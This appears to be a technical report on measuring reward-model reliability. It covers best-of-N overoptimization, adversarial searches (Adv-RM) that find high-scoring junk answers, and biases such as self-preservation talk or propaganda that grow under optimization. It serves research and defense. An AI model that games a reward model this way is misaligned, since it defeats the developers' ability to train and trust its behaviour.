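For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone. Rank all the answers a policy could write by score, and let $u$ be the share that an answer beats. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of N, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over the selected answers:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

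The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of N. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and N = 16 gives about 1.84 nats.

This made-up reward model follows the best-of-N formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| N | KL (nats) | Gain in score | Gain in true quality | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.64 | Reliable |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.63 | 0.90 | Reliable |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.14 | 0.99 | **Limit to state in the release** |
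| 256 | 4.55 | 2.56 | 1.00 | No clear gain |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.92 | 0.95 | Falling |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 3.40 | 0.83 | Falling |

True quality peaks near N = 150, but the release should state a limit below that, because the curve is too flat near the peak for a test to locate it precisely. A workable rule is to stop at the last N at which quality clearly improved over the previous N. If the margin of error for each improvement is 0.05, this rule gives N = 64.

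A limit on KL divergence set for best-of-N doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve or overoptimize a policy. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without optimizing the policy further against the reward model. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the rise in the reward model's own score. Developers could therefore describe a reward model as "reliable up to best-of-64, or until the average score has risen by 2.1 points", and name the reference policy. The score limit is only approximate, because reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between score and quality and peaked at a higher quality.

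### Newer reward models and longer training

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with current models. It used a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then used to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score reached with each proxy grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of training comparisons.

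That is very slow growth. If the formula holds beyond the tested range, going from 300,000 comparisons to 1.2 billion would add only as much quality as going from 600 to 300,000 did. The data for the smallest proxy were consistent with both $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, but clearly not with growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern also held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

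Aouad and colleagues also derive how hard a reward model should be optimized given the amount of preference data, $M$. In their simplified model, the KL budget should grow with $\log M$, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. Their experiments cover selecting and reweighting existing answers, but they leave policy training for future work.

Razin and colleagues tested longer training by running reinforcement learning for six passes through the prompts. When they trained on a proxy reward model, true quality leveled off sooner than when they trained on the true reward, and sometimes fell. Proxies that ranked a fixed set of answers well but the policy's own answers poorly tended to cause reward hacking. One proxy ranked 76% of fixed pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs written by the policy.

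A policy can start getting worse early in training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter policies with reward models of the same size. When scored by a gold model, the policy was at its best after only 50 training steps.

### Testing against a second judge

The most direct test is to draw this curve for the reward model being released. The tester samples a pool of answers to each of several hundred prompts, scores them with the reward model, and has a separate judge rate their quality. The same pool can be reused for every N up to its size. In a pool of S answers, the one ranked $i$-th from the bottom has the highest score in a fraction $\binom{i-1}{N-1}/\binom{S}{N}$ of all possible groups of N, so the tester can calculate the average quality of the top-scoring answers. The estimate is noisiest when N is close to S,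 so the pool should be several times larger than the highest N of interest.

Duan and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 prompts with N up to 405, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They compared an ordinary reward model with their own design, which builds the score from a small number of non-negative factors. The ordinary model gave its selections higher scores than their design gave its own, but the judge rated the ordinary model's selections lower.

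After a short training run, a tester can use questions with checkable answers instead of a second judge. Duan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with their reward model on 20,000 examples and compared it with the original on eight benchmarks, none of which tested safety. Instruction following rose from 72.8% to 78.2%, grade-school math slipped from 83.9% to 82.5%, and trivia accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. Such a short run is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so the policy may have learned to answer in a format the grading software accepts. A tester should read some of the answers before crediting the reward model with so large a gain.

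### Rewording the answers

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested in *reWordBench* whether reward models change their rankings when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. They altered items from RewardBench in 28 ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and adding the comment "bad" after every line of code. All ten reward models, both scalar classifiers and generative models, lost accuracy. Of the seven classifiers, the one that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

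RewardBench's math items have a flaw. The right answer always puts the result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong answer always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from more than 95% to 73%.

They also trained a reward model to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. The loss adds a penalty to the usual error in predicting a human rating $s$:

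$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

| RewardBench section | Ordinary training: original items | Ordinary training: altered items | With penalty: original items | With penalty: altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

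With the penalty, accuracy fell less from the original to the altered items in every section, but on safety the model was less accurate on both than the ordinary model. A release should report both accuracies, because the size of the drop alone would make the safety result look like an improvement. In best-of-64, a language-model judge preferred the responses selected by the model with the penalty over those selected by the ordinary model up to 59% of the time.

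*reWordBench* involves no optimization, so it can't locate a turning point. It measures one source of the errors that optimization selects for. A developer can estimate how much error this source contributes by scoring several paraphrases of each answer. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 among paraphrases of one answer and 2 among different answers to a prompt, wording accounts for a quarter of the variance.

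### Training a policy to find bad answers

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, searches for the worst cases directly. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that writes answers the target reward model likes and a second reward model dislikes. With $r_1$ as the target's score and $r_2$ as the second model's, the policy's reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T(x) \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

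$T(x)$ is the target's average score for an ordinary policy's answers to the prompt, and C is large enough that the policy never gains by falling below that average. The weight λ is usually above 1, which pushes the policy toward answers that the second model scores low. The researchers keep only the answers for which the two models' scores differ by an unusually large amount.

An attack succeeds if the target scores the planted answer above an answer that a judge prefers. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies in the ordinary way, but for three times the length of training that gave the best results.

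| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary long training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| NVIDIA 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| NVIDIA 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Skywork's model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and its 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. Most of the researchers who found these weaknesses work at NVIDIA, but the two NVIDIA model cards don't mention them.

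These success rates show that a deliberate search can find bad answers with high scores, but not how soon an ordinary policy would find them. Even after long ordinary training, the answers were often good apart from quirks such as heavy formatting. The figures from human raters are based on 50 pairs per method, so the difference between the two NVIDIA models could be due to chance. Adv-RM also misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly.

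### Do more robust reward models move the turning point?

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the planted answers to the preference data, labeled as the worse answer in each pair, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. In ordinary training, policies then kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. The best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is a wider safety margin for users who don't know when to stop training. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. RewardBench scores barely differed, at 84.0 and 83.3.

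Ensembles have a weaker record. Bukharin and colleagues report that earlier studies found ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Their own measurements help explain why, since disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among a policy's ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among the answers from Adv-RM (−0.70). Subtracting the disagreement from the reward therefore mostly adds noise early in training and becomes useful only once the policy is writing unusual answers.

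### A bias that rises along with quality

Some unwanted behavior increases under optimization even if quality never falls. In *Alignment Tampering*, researchers trained a policy to write two kinds of answers when a prompt contained "can you". One kind was helpful and repeatedly mentioned "AI". The other didn't mention "AI" and was poor, often telling users to do something harmful without a warning.

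The researchers then ran best-of-N with Skywork's reward model and three others. All four tend to score answers without the keyword "AI" higher when the content is similar. Yet the share of selected answers that mentioned "AI" rose with N with every model, because those answers were better written and were the correct choice each time.

Even a small quality gap can increase the share of biased answers. In a version where the biased answers were only slightly better, their share rose from 11% to 33% between N = 1 and N = 16, with a reward model trained on the policy's own answers. When biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the share didn't rise.

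Reward models designed to resist hacking helped only at a price. In reinforcement learning on the original policy's answers, the researchers tried three designs, each trained on preferences among those answers:

| Design | How it works | Highest share of answers with the keyword | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 100% | Above 90% |
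| RRM | Adds training pairs meant to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | Uses an information bottleneck, which limits what the model can retain about an answer | 59% | 64% |

The share started at 19%. InfoRM and RRM held back the keyword, but they held back much of the improvement too.

The researchers deliberately built the link between keyword and quality, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in normal training. The result still matters to anyone who wants safe behavior as well as better benchmark results. Testing a reward model on edited pairs can't rule out this problem. Neither can plotting quality against N, because quality was rising. A tester has to count the unwanted feature at each N. The researchers saw the same growth under best-of-N with propaganda, brand promotion and talk of self-preservation, using reward models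 trained on each policy's answers.

### Measuring without a true reward

One could object that none of these curves measures the true quality of an answer, because nobody has access to it. Gao and colleagues partly agree. Their gold model defines the truth in their experiment, so the results leave out any gap between its labels and what people actually want. Every available substitute for true quality has some such gap.

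| Substitute | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Can score millions of answers | Has exploitable weaknesses of its own |
| Language-model judge | Can follow detailed instructions | Results depend on which judge is used |
| Checkable answers | Hard to fool about correctness | Don't cover tone, honesty or most safety questions |
| Human judges | Closest to what users want | Slow, and fooled by answers that only look good |

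These weaknesses can change a conclusion. The attack on NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter reward model had a success rate of 83% when people judged it and 24% when Llama 405B did. Bukharin and colleagues used the same reward model as the gold standard in their simulated experiments. A proxy trained on its labels could also learn to reward gibberish, and the gold score would then rise along with the proxy's. Precise human evaluation is expensive. Duan and colleagues had two experts compare 50 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points.

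A developer can use an imperfect judge to find the limit of useful optimization, as long as the judge's errors differ from the reward model's. If the reward model's score keeps rising but an independent judge's ratings don't, the extra points probably come from something other than quality, and a user has good reason to stop. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence because they may share a flaw. A developer should therefore choose a judge from a different lineage, add math and code questions whose answers can be checked, and have people compare a few hundred pairs of responses near the proposed limit. If the methods give different limits, the release should state the lowest.

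## Which measurements predict results in use?

A benchmark score is useful to a downloader if it predicts how a reward model will perform in a best-of-N system or a training run, since testing this directly is expensive. Several studies have checked this by scoring a set of reward models, using each one for the same task, and comparing the scores with the results. The scores predict best-of-N results fairly well and reinforcement learning results much less well.

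### Best-of-N

For their best-of-N test, Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, using Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model fine-tuned on example conversations but not yet on preferences. Each of 113 reward models then picked from the same 16 answers. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a 0.87 correlation with the average result of its picks. Scores on the Factuality section correlated most strongly with the results, and Math scores predicted results in math and code well. Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven benchmarks requires the skills those sections test.

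The choice of policy helped produce this result. The researchers also tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but these got so many answers right that the reward model's pick often didn't matter. With these policies, results on different benchmarks stopped correlating even with each other. A weaker policy made the experiment more informative, but someone who runs best-of-16 with a strong policy on easy questions will gain less from a higher-scoring reward model.

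### The same reward models in PPO

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. They tried several settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint's average score on nine benchmarks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. A version that Ai2 had trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
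|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base, data includes Tülu pairs | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tülu base, deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tülu base, Skywork pairs only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first row, the nine reward models' benchmark scores span 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them span only 1.2. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one (60.2 vs. 59.8). Very bad reward models did produce worse policies, and the worst lowered the policy's score to 38.0. But the reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also had the top best-of-16 result and barely improved the policy, from 54.1 to 54.5.

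Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72, but this positive correlation depends on the three reward models with flipped labels. Without them, the correlation is −0.72, although the best-of-16 results for the same 14 reward models still correlate positively with the benchmark (0.66). Most of the negative correlation comes from the last two rows of the table. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the correlation is −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few runs.

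For PPO, then, the benchmark is useful mainly for ruling out bad reward models. Malik and colleagues say a good score is necessary but not sufficient, and they found the same pattern with RewardBench and RM-Bench. While building a family of reasoning models at NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*) similarly found that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't necessarily lead to the best policy.

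*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared accuracy with policy regret, which is how far a policy falls short of one optimized for the true reward. More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, more reliably with best-of-N than with PPO, but models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

### When the reward model and policy don't match

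The mismatch in the table's last row is easy to overlook because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in the training that Ai2 and Meta added afterward. A model card that described a reward model as "based on Llama 3.1 8B" would not reveal the mismatch. A difference in training stage between Tülu versions did no harm, as two of the nine successful reward models started from a later version that had already been through reinforcement learning.

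Nobody has established why the mismatch matters. In a separate test with answers from eight language models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked answers from their own family slightly higher than other reward models did, but such a slight preference doesn't obviously explain why training would fail. The scale of the scores might also matter. They repeated the mismatched runs with β lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the performance gap remained. This doesn't rule out scale, because if the Llama-based reward models produced unusually large differences between scores, training with them would have needed a higher β.

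The evidence on lineage also comes from three reward models and one policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* is a partial counterexample. Its reward model started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and its policies started from Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, a later generation of the same family. Reinforcement learning still raised the policies' scores on the chat benchmark Arena Hard by 16 to 20 points. The size of the reward model may have helped, since *Nemotron-Cascade* found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better.

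The two studies agree more closely about prompts. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs did worse when PPO used Tülu's prompts. The NVIDIA team found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they trained the policy on a subset of the reward model's prompts. They also left out math and competitive programming, because including math prompts in early experiments had lowered the score on a math competition benchmark by 2%.

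A weaker reward model also needs more careful training settings. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the NVIDIA team had to add a KL penalty, change how they averaged the loss and limit extreme scores. These changes extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The 72-billion-parameter model did about as well without them. A release that reports a successful training run should include its settings, since the same reward model could fail without them.

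### Taking the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to "take the recipe" of a top reward model rather than its trained weights. The developer would train a new reward model on the same preference data, starting from a model in the same lineage as the policy.

Two of their reward models show what this can achieve. Both were trained for one pass through the combined Tülu and Skywork data at the same learning rate.

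| Starting model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Changing the starting model lowered the benchmark score by 5 points but raised the score after PPO by almost 6. It also made best-of-16 results slightly worse, so the original checkpoint is better for someone who only wants to choose among answers.

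Under this advice, a useful release includes the full recipe: the preference pairs, the exact starting model, the training settings and the code. Ai2 published its data, so others can follow its recipe. Nobody outside Skywork can follow the recipe for its V2 models, because the 26 million preference pairs are private. Without the training data, users cannot adapt a reward model to their own policy or check it for contamination.

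Retraining also makes some of the published measurements obsolete. A new starting model can bring different values and weaknesses, and even nearly identical Ai2 runs differed by 3.7 points on RewardBench 2. The developer has to repeat the tests for length, style and exploitable features on the new reward model, so the publisher's test code is more useful here than its test results. A developer who can't afford to retrain needs at least the starting model's exact version and training stage, and the list of training prompts, to choose similar ones for the policy.

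### Reward variance

The theorem by Razin and colleagues that low score variance slows training offers a different explanation for why accurate reward models can disappoint in reinforcement learning. A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own answers. In the simplest case, a policy has one adjustable weight for each possible answer, and a training step changes the weight of answer $y$ in proportion to

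$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Suppose there are two equally likely answers. If the better one scores 1 and the worse one 0, the change for the better answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the policy initially learns 50 times more slowly from the second.

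The harder part of the proof shows that low variance in the scores also limits how quickly the steps can grow. Without this limit, training could start slowly and then speed up once the policy began to move. The result has no counterpart in best-of-N, where a reward model with perfect rankings is always the best choice.

Variance means little without a common scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. The researchers therefore normalized the scores before comparing reward models. A developer who reported raw variance could inflate it by scaling up the scores.

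### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They varied the share of training prompts that came with on-policy answers and used answers from a public dataset for the rest. ArmoRM supplied all the labels and served as the true reward. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing its rankings.

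| Prompts with on-policy answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on fixed answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Of the five trained models, the one trained without on-policy answers is the most accurate on the fixed set and the least accurate on the policy's own answers, so a developer choosing by the fixed set would pick the wrong model for this policy. Mixing the two kinds of data seems a sensible compromise, because replacing a quarter of the on-policy data with fixed answers raised accuracy on fixed answers by 10 points and lowered it on the policy's answers by only 0.4.

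After one pass of reinforcement learning, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on fixed answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These figures don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The sixth reward model was designed to have perfect accuracy and very low variance, which makes it a good test of the theorem but unlike anything a user would download. Because there are only six models, it strongly affects the correlations. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so their results can't show which of the two mattered.

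An experiment with four public reward models is closer to a downloader's situation. Their RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and which one improved the true reward most depended on the policy being trained. The model with the lowest RewardBench score gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but the true reward didn't rise to match. High variance helps a policy learn faster from a reward model, but the policy also learns the model's errors faster.

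Users can measure reward variance on their own policy without labels by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred prompts and scoring them with the reward model. Measuring accuracy on those answers takes more work because someone has to judge which are better. A publisher can report both for a few common policies, along with the normalization formula, so that users know what values to expect.

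### Accuracy in the weakest category

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used people's votes as the outcome. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each picked a better and a worse answer to every prompt. They used DPO to train a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's picks. They then entered the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes.

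The best policy scored 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original model. On the site's usual scale, people would prefer the best policy to the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Three of these four were trained with Skywork's first two reward models and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter one, all with RewardBench scores of 92 or more.

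Of the many predictors Frick and colleagues tested, accuracy on individual pairs of answers worked best, especially in the categories where a reward model was weakest. When they scored each reward model by an accuracy near the lowest it achieved across categories such as math, coding and hard prompts, the correlation with votes reached 0.80. They think this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. If they are right, a release that reports only an average leaves out the most useful figure.

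How well a reward model's scores ranked whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the quality of policies trained with it, but this measurement could still help someone choose a model for evaluation. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as voters did on hard prompts (a rank correlation of 0.95), yet it agreed with voters on only 57% of individual pairs. It might be a good choice for comparing finished chatbots, but not for training a policy.

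The experiment used answers that the original model had written before training, so the policies had little chance to find unusual answers that a reward model scores too highly. Reinforcement learning gives them many more chances.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, so those reasons can be measured too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to someone who froze during a presentation, one sympathetic and one clinical. An ordinary benchmark gives full credit to a reward model that prefers the sympathetic answer, even if it does so because that answer has bullet points.

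To detect such cases, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark item or combine existing human reviews into one. Gemini then identified the main reasons in the reference and checked whether the reward model's explanation included them. The stricter score counts a verdict as correct only if both the choice and the reasons are right.

Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks. Each was then used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on other benchmarks the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. On NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with the wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

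Ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the policies' average results, compared with 0.95 for the stricter score. But this gap depends heavily on one reward model, RRM-32B. The published correlations appear to cover seven reward models, and without RRM-32B they become 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons still helps, but it raises the correlation by 0.09 instead of 0.58.

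The researchers' training experiment is better evidence. They trained pairs of reward models from the same starting model and data. In each pair, one was rewarded for correct verdicts and the other only when its reasons were also right. Policies trained with the second kind scored higher on average at both model sizes (59.7 against 57.6, and 61.7 against 59.4). Rewarding verdicts alone raised the larger model's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%.

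The stricter score partly measures agreement with Gemini, which had the lowest rate of wrong reasons when it judged its own explanations. There can also be several good reasons to prefer an answer. The method doesn't work for scalar classifiers, which don't explain their scores.

### How strong is the evidence?

Experiments on two specialized benchmarks were smaller. Zhou and colleagues ran best-of-16 with four policies to test their counseling benchmark, *PRMB*. Ma and colleagues tested their benchmark of personal preferences with best-of-16 and PPO on a half-billion-parameter policy.

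The last column below gives a rough 95% range for each correlation, calculated from the number of reward models.

| Study | Measurement | Reward models | Use | Outcome | Correlation | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Nine benchmarks | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
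| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy in weak categories | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reward variance | 6 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model's score | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| Lai and colleagues | Correct verdict | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues | Correct verdict and reasons | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight benchmarks | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
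| Zhou and colleagues | Counseling benchmark | 9 | Best-of-16 | Similarity to a counselor's reply | 0.70 (rank) | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Ma and colleagues | Personal preferences | 6 | Best-of-16 | Fit to the user's wishes | 0.26 (rank) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | Personal preferences | 6 | PPO | Fit to the user's wishes | 0.37 (rank) | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Only the first correlation is precise, and its true range is wider because many of the 113 reward models share starting models and data. The range for the 17 PPO runs is unreliable because a few extreme reward models produce the correlation. The range for Frick and colleagues is probably too narrow because they compared many predictors and 0.80 was the best result.

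The correlation that Ma and colleagues describe as strong comes from six reward models, and a random ordering of six models would match the PPO results at least as well about a quarter of the time. They defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy is measured on about a thousand questions. That makes each model's accuracy more precise, but the correlation is still based on six models.

In every row except the one for correct verdicts alone, the researchers tested a measurement they had proposed themselves. The exception is ordinary accuracy, which served as a baseline. Independent checks are rare, but two of these studies also tested RewardBench 2. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with best-of-16 results in counseling, and accuracy on its questions had a correlation of 0.38 with Lai and colleagues' reinforcement learning results. Both figures are imprecise, but they fit the pattern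 that the benchmark predicts best-of-N results better than reinforcement learning results.

### The missing safety outcomes

The outcomes in the table are capability scores, human votes, another reward model's scores, fit to a user's wishes and similarity to a reference answer. None of the studies measured whether a better-scoring reward model made a policy less sycophantic, less willing to help with harmful requests or less likely to express false confidence. Their correlations are evidence about better benchmark results but provide almost no evidence about safe behavior.

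Even the counseling study, where safety matters most, leaves this gap. Zhou and colleagues judged the best-of-16 results with BERTScore, which measures how similar a text is to a reference. A reply could closely resemble the counselor's and still contain one judgmental sentence that hurts the client.

Training that improves one outcome can also make another much worse. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the same training that raised Arena Hard scores by 16 to 20 points lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, by 14 to 21 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives two reasons, that the training prompts resembled the test prompts and that the reward model favored qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions. The developers noticed the loss because they ran IFEval, and later training more than made up for it. A developer who doesn't test for sycophancy could miss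 a similar change. Human votes can't replace that test because people often like flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

The closest evidence comes from Leng and colleagues' work on confident wording. They found that correcting the reward for stated confidence made the trained policies less overconfident. The experiment links a specific measurement to a safety outcome, but it compares a few training methods rather than a large set of released reward models.

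A direct study would train copies of one policy, each with a different reward model of matching lineage, and test whether a reward model's tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion predicts how sycophantic its policy becomes. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.6 would take about 20 reward models, slightly more than Malik and colleagues used. If they kept their 17 trained policies, running the safety tests on those would cost far less than training new ones.

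## Can a fixed test set show that a bias has been removed?

A developer who claims to have fixed a reward model's length bias usually shows that length no longer correlates with the score on a fixed test set and that ranking accuracy hasn't dropped. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that this evidence can't establish the claim. Length often goes along with other features, such as confident wording, so a policy that no longer earns points for length may change in those features instead. The test set can't reveal this change because it doesn't contain the policy's answers.

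### Correcting one feature

The proof covers corrections that target a single feature, $\phi$. The developer runs a regression on the test set to estimate how many points, $g$, the reward model adds for each unit of the feature, and then subtracts them:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

Repeating the regression on the same test set will now give exactly zero for that feature and the same values as before for all the others. The result is guaranteed, so it shows only that the developer did the subtraction correctly.

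To judge a correction, the researchers compare two policies trained from the same reference policy with the same β, one on the original scores and one on the corrected scores. The outcome depends on how the correction changes true quality and whether it changes the average of any other unwanted feature:

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
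| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias moved elsewhere (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias moved elsewhere (harmful) |

### One set of test results, four outcomes

In the proof, every answer has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated on the test set. The four cases differ only in the reference policy, specifically in which features go together in its answers. With β = 1, training gives these averages:

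| Length and confidence in the reference policy | Length and quality in the reference policy | Confidence, original → corrected | Quality, original → corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.25 → 1.0 | Bias moved elsewhere |
| Uncorrelated | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

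A reward for length also increases whatever correlates with length in the policy's own answers. Removing the reward therefore raises quality if the policy's long answers tend to be worse than its short ones, and lowers it if they tend to be better. If the short answers tend to sound more confident, removing the reward also makes the policy sound more confident.

The test set, the original and corrected scores, and the true quality of every test answer are identical in all four cases, so any figure a developer could calculate from them is too, even if the developer knows the true quality. Adding test items or measuring more features on the test set doesn't help.

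The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, so confidence falls in the two middle cases. The researchers' definitions count any change in an unwanted feature, even a welcome one. The table reverses the sign to give cases where the policy becomes more confident, and the proof works the same way.

A second theorem shows that measuring both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is almost true by definition, because the researchers define the outcomes by those measurements. The theorem also assumes the tester can measure the true quality of the policies' answers. In practice, the tester needs a substitute for true quality, such as a judge or questions with checkable answers.

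The result can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. In a simulation where the score rose nonlinearly with answer length, the researchers changed only the average length of the answers in the fitting data, and the outcome went from a success with side effects to a harmful case of bias moving elsewhere.

### An exception, and a related result

The theorem assumes that the test answers don't come from the reference policy. If they do, and the developer knows β, a fixed set of answers can be enough in principle. The developer weights each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, first with the original scores and then with the corrected ones, to estimate what each trained policy would write. The estimate is unreliable if training favors answers that the reference policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them. A low β makes this worse, because a single answer with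 a slightly higher score can dominate the estimate for its prompt.

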